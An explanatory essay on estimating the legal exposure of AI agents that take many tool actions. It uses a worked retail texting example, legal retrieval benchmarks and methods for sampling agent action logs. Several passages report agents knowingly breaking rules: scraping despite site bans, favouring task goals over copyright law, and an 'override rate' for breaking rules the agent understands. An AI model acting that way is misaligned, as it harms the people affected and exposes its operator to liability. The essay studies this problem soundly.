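# From Legal Error Rates to Legal Risk: Estimating the Exposure of AI Agents That Act at Scale

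## Why a legal error rate is not yet a legal risk

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools. Whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read and act on, an agent can send the message, change the customer's record or pay the bill itself. Each use of a tool that has an effect outside the agent's reasoning counts as an action, and an agent doing ordinary office work can take thousands of actions a month. Some of these actions fall under privacy, advertising or copyright rules, which the agent can break much as a human clerk can.

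Researchers usually test what AI systems know about law by asking them questions with known answers. The share the system gets wrong is its legal error rate. Legal risk concerns the agent's conduct, specifically how many unlawful acts it commits and the losses they cause the people it harms and the firm that runs it. A firm that knows its agent gets 2% of legal questions wrong still doesn't know either of these.

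### The proposal for law-following AI

Much of the current interest in the problem comes from *Law-Following AI* (2025), a work of legal scholarship by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principal (the person or organization they work for) orders them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when doing so serves the principal's interests. A henchman might still avoid many offenses, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

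The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues depends on an agent working out what the law requires and then acting on it. They are fairly optimistic about the legal reasoning. They concede that language models recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time in LegalBench, a set of legal tests from 2023, but they expect reasonably reliable analysis by the time agents can do whatever a human expert does at a computer. They are much less confident that agents will obey the law, and do not expect it by default. They accept that an agent might sometimes run a legal risk, and they leave open how rigorously it should follow which laws. But they say it should avoid an "undue risk" of breaking the law, and applying that standard requires some estimate of how large the risk is.

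More than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields discussed law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports a disagreement that depends partly on the same missing number, the size of the legal risk. Some participants thought that ordinary liability, adapted from the rules that make employers answer for their employees, would give private firms enough reason to keep their agents lawful. Skeptics replied that insurers will carry much of the cost, so liability will improve behavior only if insurers can price the risk or actively reduce it. Some participants also worried that software that obeys every rule to the letter would apply some rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

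The proceedings also list what to check before treating a benchmark score as a forecast: whether the test inputs resemble real ones, how subjective the right answers are, whether those answers stay right over time, and whether the questions could have leaked into training data or a developer could game the test in some other way. A set of legal questions does not closely resemble an agent's work, because every item raises a legal question and most of an agent's actions do not.

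### Where answers and actions come apart

An agent that works for a retailer might look up stock, update product pages and tell customers where their parcels are. Laws apply to all of this in a loose sense, but whether these actions are lawful doesn't depend on any legal decision by the agent. A smaller number of its actions, such as sending a marketing text to someone who may have opted out, do depend on the agent getting a rule right. Only in these actions can the agent's legal mistake lead to a violation.

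A test gives the agent the legal question, but an agent working through a list of phone numbers to meet a sales target may not notice that an old opt-out or the hour of the day matters. *ScrapeBench* (2026) comes closer to working conditions than a question set does. It gave agents web tasks in which website policies prohibited scraping, the automated copying of a site's content. Under neutral instructions, the agents complied less than 5% of the time. That rate is not a good estimate of compliance with the law as a whole, because obeying a ban on scraping can mean giving up the task. The rate alone also doesn't distinguish an agent that never looked at the policy from one that read it and scraped anyway.

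Other tests narrow the explanation somewhat. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) scored the tool calls that agents made on harmless-looking requests, across 600 categories in six areas of EU law. Giving the agents the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but did not make it complete. Failure to find the law can't explain the violations that remained, which leaves misreading it or setting it aside. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put task performance ahead of US copyright law, which suggests that they set the law aside.

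Mistakes about the law can also be too permissive or too strict, and only the permissive ones lead to violations. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) amended the US rules on opting out of automated texts. The National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) explains that a customer who opts out of an informational text, such as a payment reminder, need no longer lose every other kind of informational message from that sender. An agent that still applied the older, broader reading of an opt-out after the change takes effect on November 25 would withhold fraud alerts that it could lawfully send, which is a legal error but not a violation.

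An agent can easily make the opposite mistake from the same document. An opt-out from a marketing text ends consent to all marketing texts from that sender. Suppose the agent instead applies the narrower rule for informational texts, so that when a customer replies "stop" to a message about shoes, it goes on to text her about coats. An exam would count this as one wrong answer, but at work the agent would commit a violation each time the situation came up. Such errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, because they share a cause.

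### Strict liability

An agent's good intentions often make no legal difference. Under strict liability, an actor is liable for an act even without knowing it was unlawful or being careless. Speeding is a common example. In *People v. Caddy* (1975), a driver in Colorado had gone 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone while his speedometer read 10 miles an hour too low. There was no evidence that he knew or should have known about the fault. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed a lower court's order of acquittal because the speeding statute contained no mental element and, in its view, public policy should make drivers responsible for the safety of their own vehicles.

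A Kansas case is closer to the situation of a firm that delegates work to software. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a driver who had been going 77 mph in a 55 mph zone blamed a cruise control that had stuck while accelerating. The Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld his conviction, reasoning that drivers cannot shed their duty by handing part of the driving to a device. It distinguished failures of essential parts such as the brakes, and accepted that an unforeseen event the driver neither caused nor could prevent would be a defense. Other courts will have to decide how far this reasoning applies to software that plans its own steps, but it does not favor an operator whose defense is that the agent got the law wrong.

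Strict-liability crimes are rare and controversial, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O, and courts hesitate to read them into a statute. Legislatures can still create them. Smith's *Strict Liability Crimes* cites the US Supreme Court's view that lawmakers have wide latitude to leave knowledge and diligence out of an offense. Civil statutes can also impose strict liability. One example is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which covers marketing texts. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has called it a strict-liability statute, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Severson quotes another court that held a sender's good faith immaterial to liability under the Act, but relevant to whether the court should triple the damages.

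It therefore makes sense for a risk estimate to count unlawful acts first and consider states of mind when estimating the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar position for offenses that do require a guilty mind. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not machines can have intentions, and they think the false statements should matter more to public policy than the agent's moral culpability.

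### The chain of rates

Two formulas connect legal mistakes to unlawful acts:

v = t × u

u = (1 − q)b + q(e + k)

The violation rate v is the share of all the agent's actions that are unlawful. It equals the touch rate t, the share of actions that depend on a legal rule, times the unlawful-act rate u, the share of those rule-touching actions that are unlawful. The second formula divides the rule-touching actions by whether the agent checked the law before acting, which it did for a share q of them. The remaining 1 − q are unlawful at rate b. Checked actions are unlawful either because the agent wrongly concluded that it was free to act (rate e) or because it understood the rule correctly and broke it anyway (rate k). No single action can be both, so the two rates add.

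The running example illustrates this with invented numbers. The retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 300 are marketing texts. Twenty consent and quiet-hours rules govern these texts, and each rule covers 15 of them.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | touch rate | share of actions whose lawfulness depends on a legal rule the agent has to get right | 3% |
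| q | checked share | share of rule-touching actions in which the agent looks into the law before it acts | 90% |
| b | unchecked unlawful rate | share of unchecked rule-touching actions that turn out unlawful | 23% |
| e | wrong-permission rate | share of checked actions in which the agent wrongly concludes that the act is allowed or that no duty applies | 2% |
| k | override rate | share of checked actions in which the agent has the rule right and breaks it anyway | 1% |
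| u | unlawful-act rate | share of rule-touching actions that are unlawful | 5% |
| v | violation rate | unlawful actions as a share of all actions | 0.15% |

Twenty rules is a plausible number for a retailer that sells across the United States. Several states have extended their own telephone-marketing laws to text messages, according to Goodwin Procter's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) And Mini-TCPAs* (2026). The same review shows that the meaning of some rules is unsettled. The federal quiet-hours rule allows solicitations only between 8 am and 9 pm, and in March 2025 the FCC asked for comment on whether it covers texts to people who had consented in writing. If a retailer texted such a customer at 9:30 pm, an analyst could at best estimate the probability that a court would find the text unlawful. The example ignores this uncertainty and treats every text as either lawful or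 unlawful.

The agent checks the law for 270 of the 300 texts and sends the other 30 without checking. In an average month, the 30 unchecked texts produce 6.9 violations. Among the 270 checked texts, 5.4 violations occur because the agent wrongly concludes that a text is permitted, and 2.7 because it overrides a rule it knows. The total is 15 unlawful texts, which is 5% of the texts and 0.15% of all actions. Unchecked texts contribute 2.3 percentage points to u, wrong answers 1.8 and overrides 0.9.

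The 23% for unchecked texts and the 2% for e measure different things. The unchecked rate is how often a text that the agent picked for commercial reasons alone breaks a rule. The wrong-permission rate, e, is the share of all checked texts, including lawful ones, that break a rule and that the agent wrongly permits. An examiner who tested the agent only on unlawful proposals would therefore find a higher error rate than the one that belongs in the formula.

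Using the error rate alone can overestimate or underestimate the number of violations. Multiplying 2% by the agent's 10,000 actions gives 200 violations a month, about thirteen times the true figure. Multiplying 2% by the 300 texts gives 6, well under half the true figure.

Correcting the agent's legal errors would prevent only a little more than a third of the violations. If the agent never again gave a wrong permission, u would fall from 5% to 3.2%, leaving nearly ten unlawful texts a month. This is the best case, because it assumes that the agent obeys every rule it newly gets right, and an agent that overrides some rules it knows would presumably override some of these too. The retailer would do slightly better by getting the agent to check the law before every text, even if its legal answers were no more accurate. This would reduce u to 3%, as long as e and k stayed the same on the newly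 checked texts.

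## Measuring how often the system gets the law wrong, with and without retrieval

Published tests of legal AI rarely report the wrong-permission rate e that the formula uses. Most give a single percentage of correct answers, which doesn't separate permissive mistakes (missing a rule that exists) from strict ones (finding a rule that doesn't exist). To choose a value for e, a firm needs a test that counts each kind of mistake.

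### Accuracy and missed rules

Afane, Hariri and colleagues ran such a test in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), using unemployment insurance, an area in which every US state has its own rules. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling a comparison of those rules, and Hariri and Ho turned that comparison into a question set called LaborBench in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025). The 2026 test asked three tools 1,647 yes/no questions, such as whether a given state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit. Two of them, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, are the fifty-state survey features of the main commercial legal research services. The third, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), is an academic tool that some of the testers had helped to build.

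STARA answered 83% of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. A firm choosing between the commercial tools on accuracy would pick Lexis+ AI, which missed 71% of the provisions on the department's list, compared with 9% for Westlaw AI and 13% for STARA. Lexis+ AI still got 64% of the questions right because it seldom answered yes and the correct answer was often no. An agent that relied on it would find no rule in most of the cases where there was one, and would go ahead with the action.

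The usual name for the share of existing provisions that a tool finds is recall. One minus recall is the miss rate, and e follows from it:

e = (share of checked actions that would break a rule if the agent went ahead) × (miss rate)

In the running example, the agent picks its texts for commercial reasons whether or not it then looks up the law. Of the texts it doesn't check, 23% are unlawful, so 23% is a fair guess for the share of checked texts that would be unlawful without the check. A wrong-permission rate of 2% then implies a miss rate of just under 9%, about the same as Westlaw AI's. The table applies this conversion to each tool and leaves the example's other rates unchanged. "Ordinary retrieval" is the best system from Hariri and Ho's earlier test. That system searched for relevant passages and passed them to a language model.

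| Tool | Accuracy | Miss rate | Implied e | Unlawful texts a month (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 71% | 16.3% | 54 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 19% | 4.4% | 21 |
| STARA | 83% | 13% | 3.0% | 18 |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 11% | 2.5% | 16 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 9% | 2.1% | 15 |

Unemployment insurance law differs from marketing law, so the last two columns illustrate the arithmetic and don't forecast any product's performance. Even so, the least accurate tool in the table leads to the fewest unlawful texts.

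Westlaw AI kept its misses low by answering yes far too often. It reported 596 provisions that were not on the department's list, compared with 181 for STARA and 97 for Lexis+ AI. A program that answered yes to every question would miss nothing and still get 50% right. If the retailer's agent raised false objections at Westlaw AI's rate, it would hold back more than a hundred lawful texts a month. The retailer would lose sales and probably be tempted to loosen the check. So the retailer can't choose a tool by its miss rate alone, although that is the rate that determines e.

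Which error is permissive also depends on who is acting. A private firm may generally do whatever no rule forbids, so its agent breaks the law by missing rules. A public agency usually needs statutory authority to act, so its agent breaks the law by relying on authority that doesn't exist. On the food stamp question, Westlaw AI reported authority in 21 states that the department had not listed, and 20 of those reports were wrong. For Alaska, it cited provisions on child support and on recovering food stamps, neither of which lets the state take money from unemployment benefits. A state agency whose agent relied on these answers would have taken money from claimants unlawfully. Lexis+ AI never wrongly reported authority on this question, so it would have been the safer tool for that agency.

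### Errors in the answer key

The table includes a corrected row because the department's list, which served as the answer key, was incomplete. STARA reported 181 provisions that the department had not listed. The testers checked them against the statute and found that STARA was right about 135. Counting those provisions raises its accuracy from 83% to 92% and lowers its miss rate from 13% to 11%. By the same figures, the government's lawyers had missed roughly one in six of the provisions now known. A firm that measures its agent against a lawyer's memo should expect the memo to have gaps as well.

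The correction is incomplete, which matters for e. Afane and colleagues did not systematically recheck the cases in which both STARA and the department found nothing. The count therefore leaves out any provision that both overlooked, and the true miss rate could be higher than 11%. They also corrected only STARA's scores. The department had overlooked self-employment programs or the laws authorizing them in five states, of which Westlaw AI found three and Lexis+ AI two. Westlaw AI's miss rate might therefore be higher than 9% against a complete key.

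STARA's misses were also unevenly spread, with 24 of the 69 coming from two of the 40 types of question. The tool splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each depends on, and narrows the set with a keyword filter. A language model then judges each remaining provision against the question. The testers mainly blame the keyword filter, which removed provisions with unusual wording before the model could read them. In some states the rule was in a regulation or an agency policy, but STARA searched only statutes.

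An average miss rate does not show whether a system misses the same rules repeatedly. If one of the retailer's quiet-hours rules were in a regulation its agent never searched, the agent would miss that rule every time it applied.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means searching a collection of legal texts and giving the model the passages found before it answers. Without it, the model relies on what it retained from training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested vendors' claims that retrieval nearly eliminates false answers in legal research products, using more than 200 legal queries in the spring of 2024. The commercial tools, which all used retrieval, hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-4 without retrieval did so 43% of the time, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

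Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, and they don't measure wrong permissions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Such errors can make an agent too strict or too permissive. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as law, citing the decision that had struck it down, and an agent that believed this would have been too strict. Westlaw's research assistant described a covenant against running a grocery store as potentially unenforceable, although the court had reversed that finding. A firm that acted on the answer could have opened a grocery store in breach of the covenant.

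Hariri and Ho come closer to measuring retrieval's effect on e, because they ran the same yes/no questions with and without it. On average, retrieval raised accuracy from 54% to 66% and cut the miss rate from 48% to 19%. The average miss rate depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which missed 89% of the provisions without retrieval and 36% with it. Retrieval removed about half of the misses for GPT-4o mini (from 24% to 12%) and slightly more for DeepSeek V3 (from 33% to 15%). These models are from 2024, and newer ones may already know more law, in which case retrieval would help less on rules that have not changed.

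An agent with retrieval can still get the law wrong if it fails to find the right provision or misreads it. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand. The search returned five passages, which included the right provision 93% of the time, but the model cited that provision only 73% of the time. Even when it cited the right provision, its answer was correct only 79% of the time. With 30 cases, the true rate of correct citations could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 88%, but the results suggest that much of the remaining error arose after the search had succeeded.

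More important for agents, the model judged none of the five passages relevant in almost a fifth of cases. The prompt had told it that a missing citation could mean the answer was no, and in these cases it found only 12% of the provisions that existed. An agent built this way treats a failed search as permission to act. The retailer could instead treat "nothing relevant found" as an unresolved question and hold back the text. Some lawful messages would go unsent, but failed searches would not raise e.

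Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, focused more on the search itself. They wrote 100 difficult questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passages found by one of three retrievers. With the best retriever, the models answered 93% and 95% of the questions correctly. With the other two, they answered 73% to 77% correctly. Switching between the language models changed the average by less than two points. The Butlers' company makes the best retriever, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, although an internal review rated the grading 99% accurate.

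The disagreement with Hariri and Ho probably arises because the right passage was harder to find in the Butlers' test. The Butlers deliberately worded their questions to share few words with the relevant text, and the two weaker retrievers found the marked passage only about half the time. Hariri and Ho searched only unemployment insurance law, which made the right provision easier to find. A retailer with twenty known consent and quiet-hours rules is closer to Hariri and Ho's situation. Its agent has little to search through, so most of its remaining errors should come from misreading the rules or misapplying them to a customer.

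Error rates in later tests were still well above zero. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, estimated that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinated. Some errors involved details such as "shall not", where a misreading can turn a prohibition into a permission. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight retrieval systems on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The most reliable system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers.

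Das and colleagues also report a narrower measure that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. It should never exceed the broader one, yet for the same system on the civil code, the narrower rate is twice as high (16.6% against 8.3%). The published definitions don't explain this, so the figures are better treated as rough.

According to LLRX, the evaluation company Vals AI reported in October 2025 that lawyers answered 69% of its legal research questions correctly, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 78% to 81% for specialized legal products. A retailer that replaces a clerk's judgment with an agent's may therefore make fewer legal mistakes per question. But it may also ask far more questions, and these scores don't separate mistakes that allow illegal actions from mistakes that forbid legal ones.

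### Law that has changed

Without retrieval, a model can only apply the law as it stood when its training ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured the effect in *Asking For An Old Friend* with 115 questions on German statutes that had changed after the models' training. In one, a tenant objects by email to the termination of her lease. The objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature until January 1, 2025, when email became sufficient. If a landlord's AI agent applied the old rule, it would treat a valid objection as void.

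Without outside texts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome in 24% of these cases and GPT-5.1 in 40%. Guessing would do better on questions with two possible answers, so the models were often applying the repealed rule. GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined only 22 times. With web search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome 63% of the time and GPT-5.1 47%.

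The most effective approach was retrieval with a date filter. The system extracted the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of the statute not in force on that date, and then searched the remaining text for relevant passages. This raised the share of correct outcomes to between 83% and 87%. The legal reasoning was fully correct in about half of the answers, compared with none when the system had no outside text.

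These percentages can't be used directly as e, because Prior and colleagues kept only questions in which the amendment decides the answer, and most of the rules an agent applies on a given day have not just changed. Their result is more useful when combined with a count of the agent's rules that have recently changed. Suppose one of the retailer's twenty rules has become stricter since the model's training and the agent always applies the old version. The rule governs 5% of the texts, and 23% of those would now be unlawful. If the agent does as well as before on the other nineteen rules, e, the wrong-permission rate, rises by half, from 2% to about 3%. If a rule has instead become looser, as the FCC's opt-out rule for informational texts has, an agent that hasn't learned of the change will merely be too strict.

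Date filtering only helps if the collection is current and old versions carry end dates. Statute books don't always make it easy to assign those dates. Some of STARA's mistakes came from provisions that remained in the code but applied only to past years, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000.

### Carrying a published rate over to an agent

The questions in a test seldom resemble the ones an agent meets. Testers often look for hard cases, as the Butlers did, because a test that every system passes is of little use. Routine questions about quiet hours should be easier, which would make published error rates too high for the retailer. But a different mix of questions can also raise the error rate. When a legal expert wrote new questions for Das and colleagues, the share of the GPT-5 system's answers on the civil code that contained an unsupported claim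 rose from 8% to 34%. On the GDPR, the share for a GPT-4 system that searched by meaning fell from 20% to 4%. A firm that had picked the best system on the first set of questions would have had a mediocre one on the second, although the weakest model remained among the worst and Das and colleagues conclude that their findings carry over to the new questions.

Error rates also vary by location. LLRX describes a 2025 study that gave models the same legal scenarios set in different cities and found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. In Hariri and Ho's tests, performance with retrieval also varied widely by state and was worst for Virginia. A retailer that sells nationwide should weight each state's error rate by the number of texts it sends there.

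Test results also lag behind the products. The Butlers' test, published in March 2026, covers some of the most recent models with published figures here, and even those are now at least several months old. The comparison of lawyers with ChatGPT used products from July 2025, and the tools Magesh and colleagues tested are from early 2024. Better models will probably have lower error rates, but we can't tell from old tests by how much. Accuracy also depends on a product's settings. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

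Agents also have to write their own legal questions, and those questions can contain mistakes. An agent with a sales target might ask whether a customer who agreed to marketing texts can receive one at 8:30 pm. If she opted out last week, a correct answer about quiet hours still leads to an unlawful text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people without lawyers bring mistaken legal premises to a model, the model will probably accept them and build on them, though the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

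Studies differ on whether systems do worse on questions with false premises. Das and colleagues found that GPT-5 with keyword search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to the expert's GDPR questions with false premises, compared with 16% for general research questions. Magesh and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy was highest on questions with false premises. Their questions may have contained more obvious mistakes, such as getting a famous judge's vote wrong, which a model can correct from general knowledge. An agent's false premises will more often concern the facts of one customer's account, which a collection of statutes can't correct.

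For these reasons a published miss rate is a starting point, and the retailer would do better to measure its own. It could write proposed texts that break each of its twenty rules, and similar texts that comply, and run them through the agent with the same prompts, search tools and customer records it uses at work. The miss rate is the share of unlawful texts the agent permits, weighted by how often each rule comes up. Multiplying the miss rate by the share of real proposals that would break a rule gives e.

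Detecting small improvements this way requires a large test set. To distinguish a 9% miss rate from a 4.5% one at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the retailer would need nearly 500 unlawful test texts for each version of the agent.

### Halving the error rate

Suppose the retailer improves its retrieval enough to halve e from 2% to 1%, roughly the proportional gain that retrieval gave GPT-4o mini on LaborBench. With the other rates unchanged,

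u = 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × (1% + 1%) = 4.1%

Retrieval lowers the unlawful-act rate only from 5% to 4.1%, so the agent sends about 12 unlawful texts a month instead of 15. Retrieval doesn't help with texts the agent never checks, and it doesn't stop the agent from overriding a rule it has understood.

Even this gain assumes the agent looks up the law as often as before. More thorough searches take longer, and STARA needed about 20 minutes to answer a batch of five questions for one state. If a slower tool led the agent to check just under 86% of its texts instead of 90%, u would return to 5%.

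## Estimating how often an agent's actions touch a legal rule

Better legal answers prevent violations only when an action touches a legal rule, so the retailer also needs to know how often its agent's actions do. The running example assumed a touch rate t of 3%. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of t for a real agent, so a firm that wants the figure will have to estimate it from its own records.

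Legal benchmarks can't show how often an agent's actions touch a legal rule, because the testers choose the tasks. The violation rate in *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance*, for example, is the share of tasks in which the agent selected at least one restricted asset. It doesn't measure how often an agent at work has to choose between restricted and free material. Counting laws, such as federal criminal provisions, doesn't help either, since an agent may never encounter most of them.

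### What studies of agent use have counted

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build agents on its Claude models, and had Claude classify each call from its context. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, such as an email to a customer. It found a human in the loop in 73%, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

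For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand, and it could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls per task, such as a coding agent that edits the same file repeatedly.

The 0.8% is a poor stand-in for t, because whether an action can be undone has little to do with whether a law governs it. An agent that deletes a temporary file can't restore it but breaks no law. Showing a patient's medical record to the wrong person may well break privacy law, even though the record itself doesn't change. For the retailer, using 0.8% would give 80 rule-touching actions a month and, at an unlawful-act rate of 5%, 4 violations instead of 15.

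*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied the tools available to agents instead of the tool calls they make. It covered 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyze it and "action" tools that change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

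Downloads count installations, however, and one installation may lead to thousands of calls or none. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the software packages in the study, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. A firm that installed an email package only to read messages would still count toward the share of action tools.

Stein also estimated how consequential each tool was by matching it to an occupation. Each occupation has a score from a US government survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. But the score describes a whole job, and legality depends on the individual act. A systems administrator who restarts the wrong server can do expensive damage without breaking any law, while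 a marketing text to a customer who has opted out is unlawful even though it does very little harm.

These studies do show why an average touch rate for all agents would be little use to the retailer. Coding would dominate the average, and most edits to code raise no legal question. The average would also go out of date quickly. Stein counted 47 published packages that let agents make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and payments are more heavily regulated than most office work.

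### Which laws an agent's actions trigger

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of agent, what each typically does and which EU laws those actions trigger. The table condenses this list. The AI Act is the EU's general regulation of AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk.

| Kind of agent | Typical actions | EU laws they can trigger |
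|---|---|---|
| Customer service | looks up orders, issues refunds | GDPR; AI Act duty to disclose that customers are dealing with AI |
| Recruitment | ranks CVs, drafts rejections | AI Act high-risk rules; GDPR limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | writes, tests and deploys code | AI Act transparency duties; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products |
| Finance | processes invoices, triggers payments | GDPR; AI Act high-risk rules if it assesses creditworthiness |
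| Sales and marketing | writes to prospects, publishes posts | GDPR rules on profiling; ePrivacy Directive; AI Act transparency duties |
| Research | searches and summarizes documents | copyright; AI Act transparency duties |
| IT operations | restarts services, installs patches | NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity if it serves an essential service |
| Healthcare | summarizes records, suggests diagnoses | medical device rules; AI Act high-risk rules; GDPR rules on health data |
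| Personal assistant | drafts replies, books travel | GDPR; ePrivacy Directive |

The same language model can appear in every row. It triggers only the AI Act's transparency duties when it summarizes meeting notes, but it falls under the high-risk rules when it ranks job applicants. The touch rate therefore depends on the agent's job, so the retailer can't adopt a rate from the company that sold it the model. The rate also depends on the date. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the high-risk duties were due to apply from August. An amendment has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

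A list of triggered laws still doesn't give t. Nannini and colleagues consider the GDPR practically unavoidable because agents handle personal data in their prompts, web searches and logs. They didn't measure this, but if they are right, almost every action of an agent with European customers triggers at least one law. With t near 100% and u still at 5%, the retailer would expect about 500 violations a month.

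The estimate goes wrong because a law can apply to an action that is very unlikely to break it, and such actions don't count toward t. When the agent tells a customer where her parcel is, it uses her name and address, so the GDPR may apply. But the retailer settled its legal basis for using them before the agent acted, and the message goes to the person who placed the order. Similarly, the retailer can meet the duty to disclose the use of AI with a fixed notice in every chat.

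AI-specific laws mostly regulate an agent's individual actions indirectly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compared six regimes, including the AI Act and India's data protection law, and concluded that they apply to those actions only through the general duties of the firm that deploys the agent and a requirement for a stop button. Most rules that make a single act unlawful are older and have nothing to do with AI, such as the consent rules for marketing text messages.

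Rejecting a job applicant without any human decision counts toward t, because the GDPR limits such decisions and the agent has to apply those limits correctly when it acts. A tool's name doesn't always reveal that an action touches a legal rule. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant about the weather near her oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer center, when the city would have been enough. The service can now infer that the user probably has cancer, and the agent may have broken the GDPR's rule against sharing more personal data than the purpose requires.

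Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests and found unnecessary sensitive data in 81% to 88% of the resulting tool calls. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%. Li and Xu wrote the requests to contain personal information, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old. They also don't claim that every such call is unlawful. But a firm that left lookups out of its sample because they only read data would miss this kind of exposure.

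Doing nothing can violate some duties. The NIS2 Directive gives the operator of an essential service 24 hours to report certain security incidents. Spain's data protection authority has called for strict retention periods for what agents store in memory, so a customer note that was lawful to save can become unlawful to keep. An agent's log has no entry for a report it failed to send or a note it failed to delete. The retailer should therefore list such duties separately, with their deadlines and how often each arises in a year, and add any missed ones to the formula's total.

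### Sampling the action log

Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. From this, a lawyer can list the rules that might decide whether an action is lawful. Two lawyers then take a random sample from the action log and separately mark each action whose lawfulness depends on one of those rules. They need to see the name of the tool, the content of each call and the customer's record.

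Suppose they label 1,000 actions and find that 30 touch a rule. The best estimate of t is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. This twofold spread carries over to the final estimate, since v = t × u. Even if the retailer knew that u was exactly 5%, its estimate would range from 11 to 21 unlawful texts a month. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels.

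Sampling by tool type is cheaper. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 monthly actions come from one messaging tool, which sends 1,200 parcel notices and 300 marketing texts. The lawyers label 500 messages and 500 of the other 8,500 actions. On average they will find 100 rule-touching actions among the messages and none among the rest. Dividing 100 by 1,000 would give 10%, which is too high because they sampled messages far more heavily than everything else. Weighting the message results by the tool's 15% share of all actions puts t between about 2.5% and 3.6%.

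Although none of the other 500 actions was found to touch a rule, as many as 0.6% of the remaining 8,500 still could. That is about 50 actions a month, which would raise the upper end of the estimate to 4.1%. Almost half of the upward uncertainty therefore comes from actions that look harmless.

Tool type is less informative for agents that work through a web browser or run their own code, because the same tool can check a price or publish a customer's photograph. Stein found that packages offering such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. A retailer could group these agents' actions by website or task instead.

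The retailer also has to count actions the same way throughout. If its log also includes 10,000 internal steps that affect nothing outside the agent, t measured on the whole log falls to 1.5%, although the agent sends the same number of unlawful texts. Applying this 1.5% to only the 10,000 external actions would wrongly halve the estimate.

### Disagreement and missed rules

The two lawyers won't mark exactly the same actions. One may treat a parcel notice that ends with a discount code as marketing when the other doesn't. Suppose that in the simple random sample of 1,000, one lawyer marks 30 actions and the other marks 40, with 25 in common. They agree on 98% of the sample, mainly because most actions obviously raise no legal question. Of the 45 actions that at least one of them marked, they agree on just over half.

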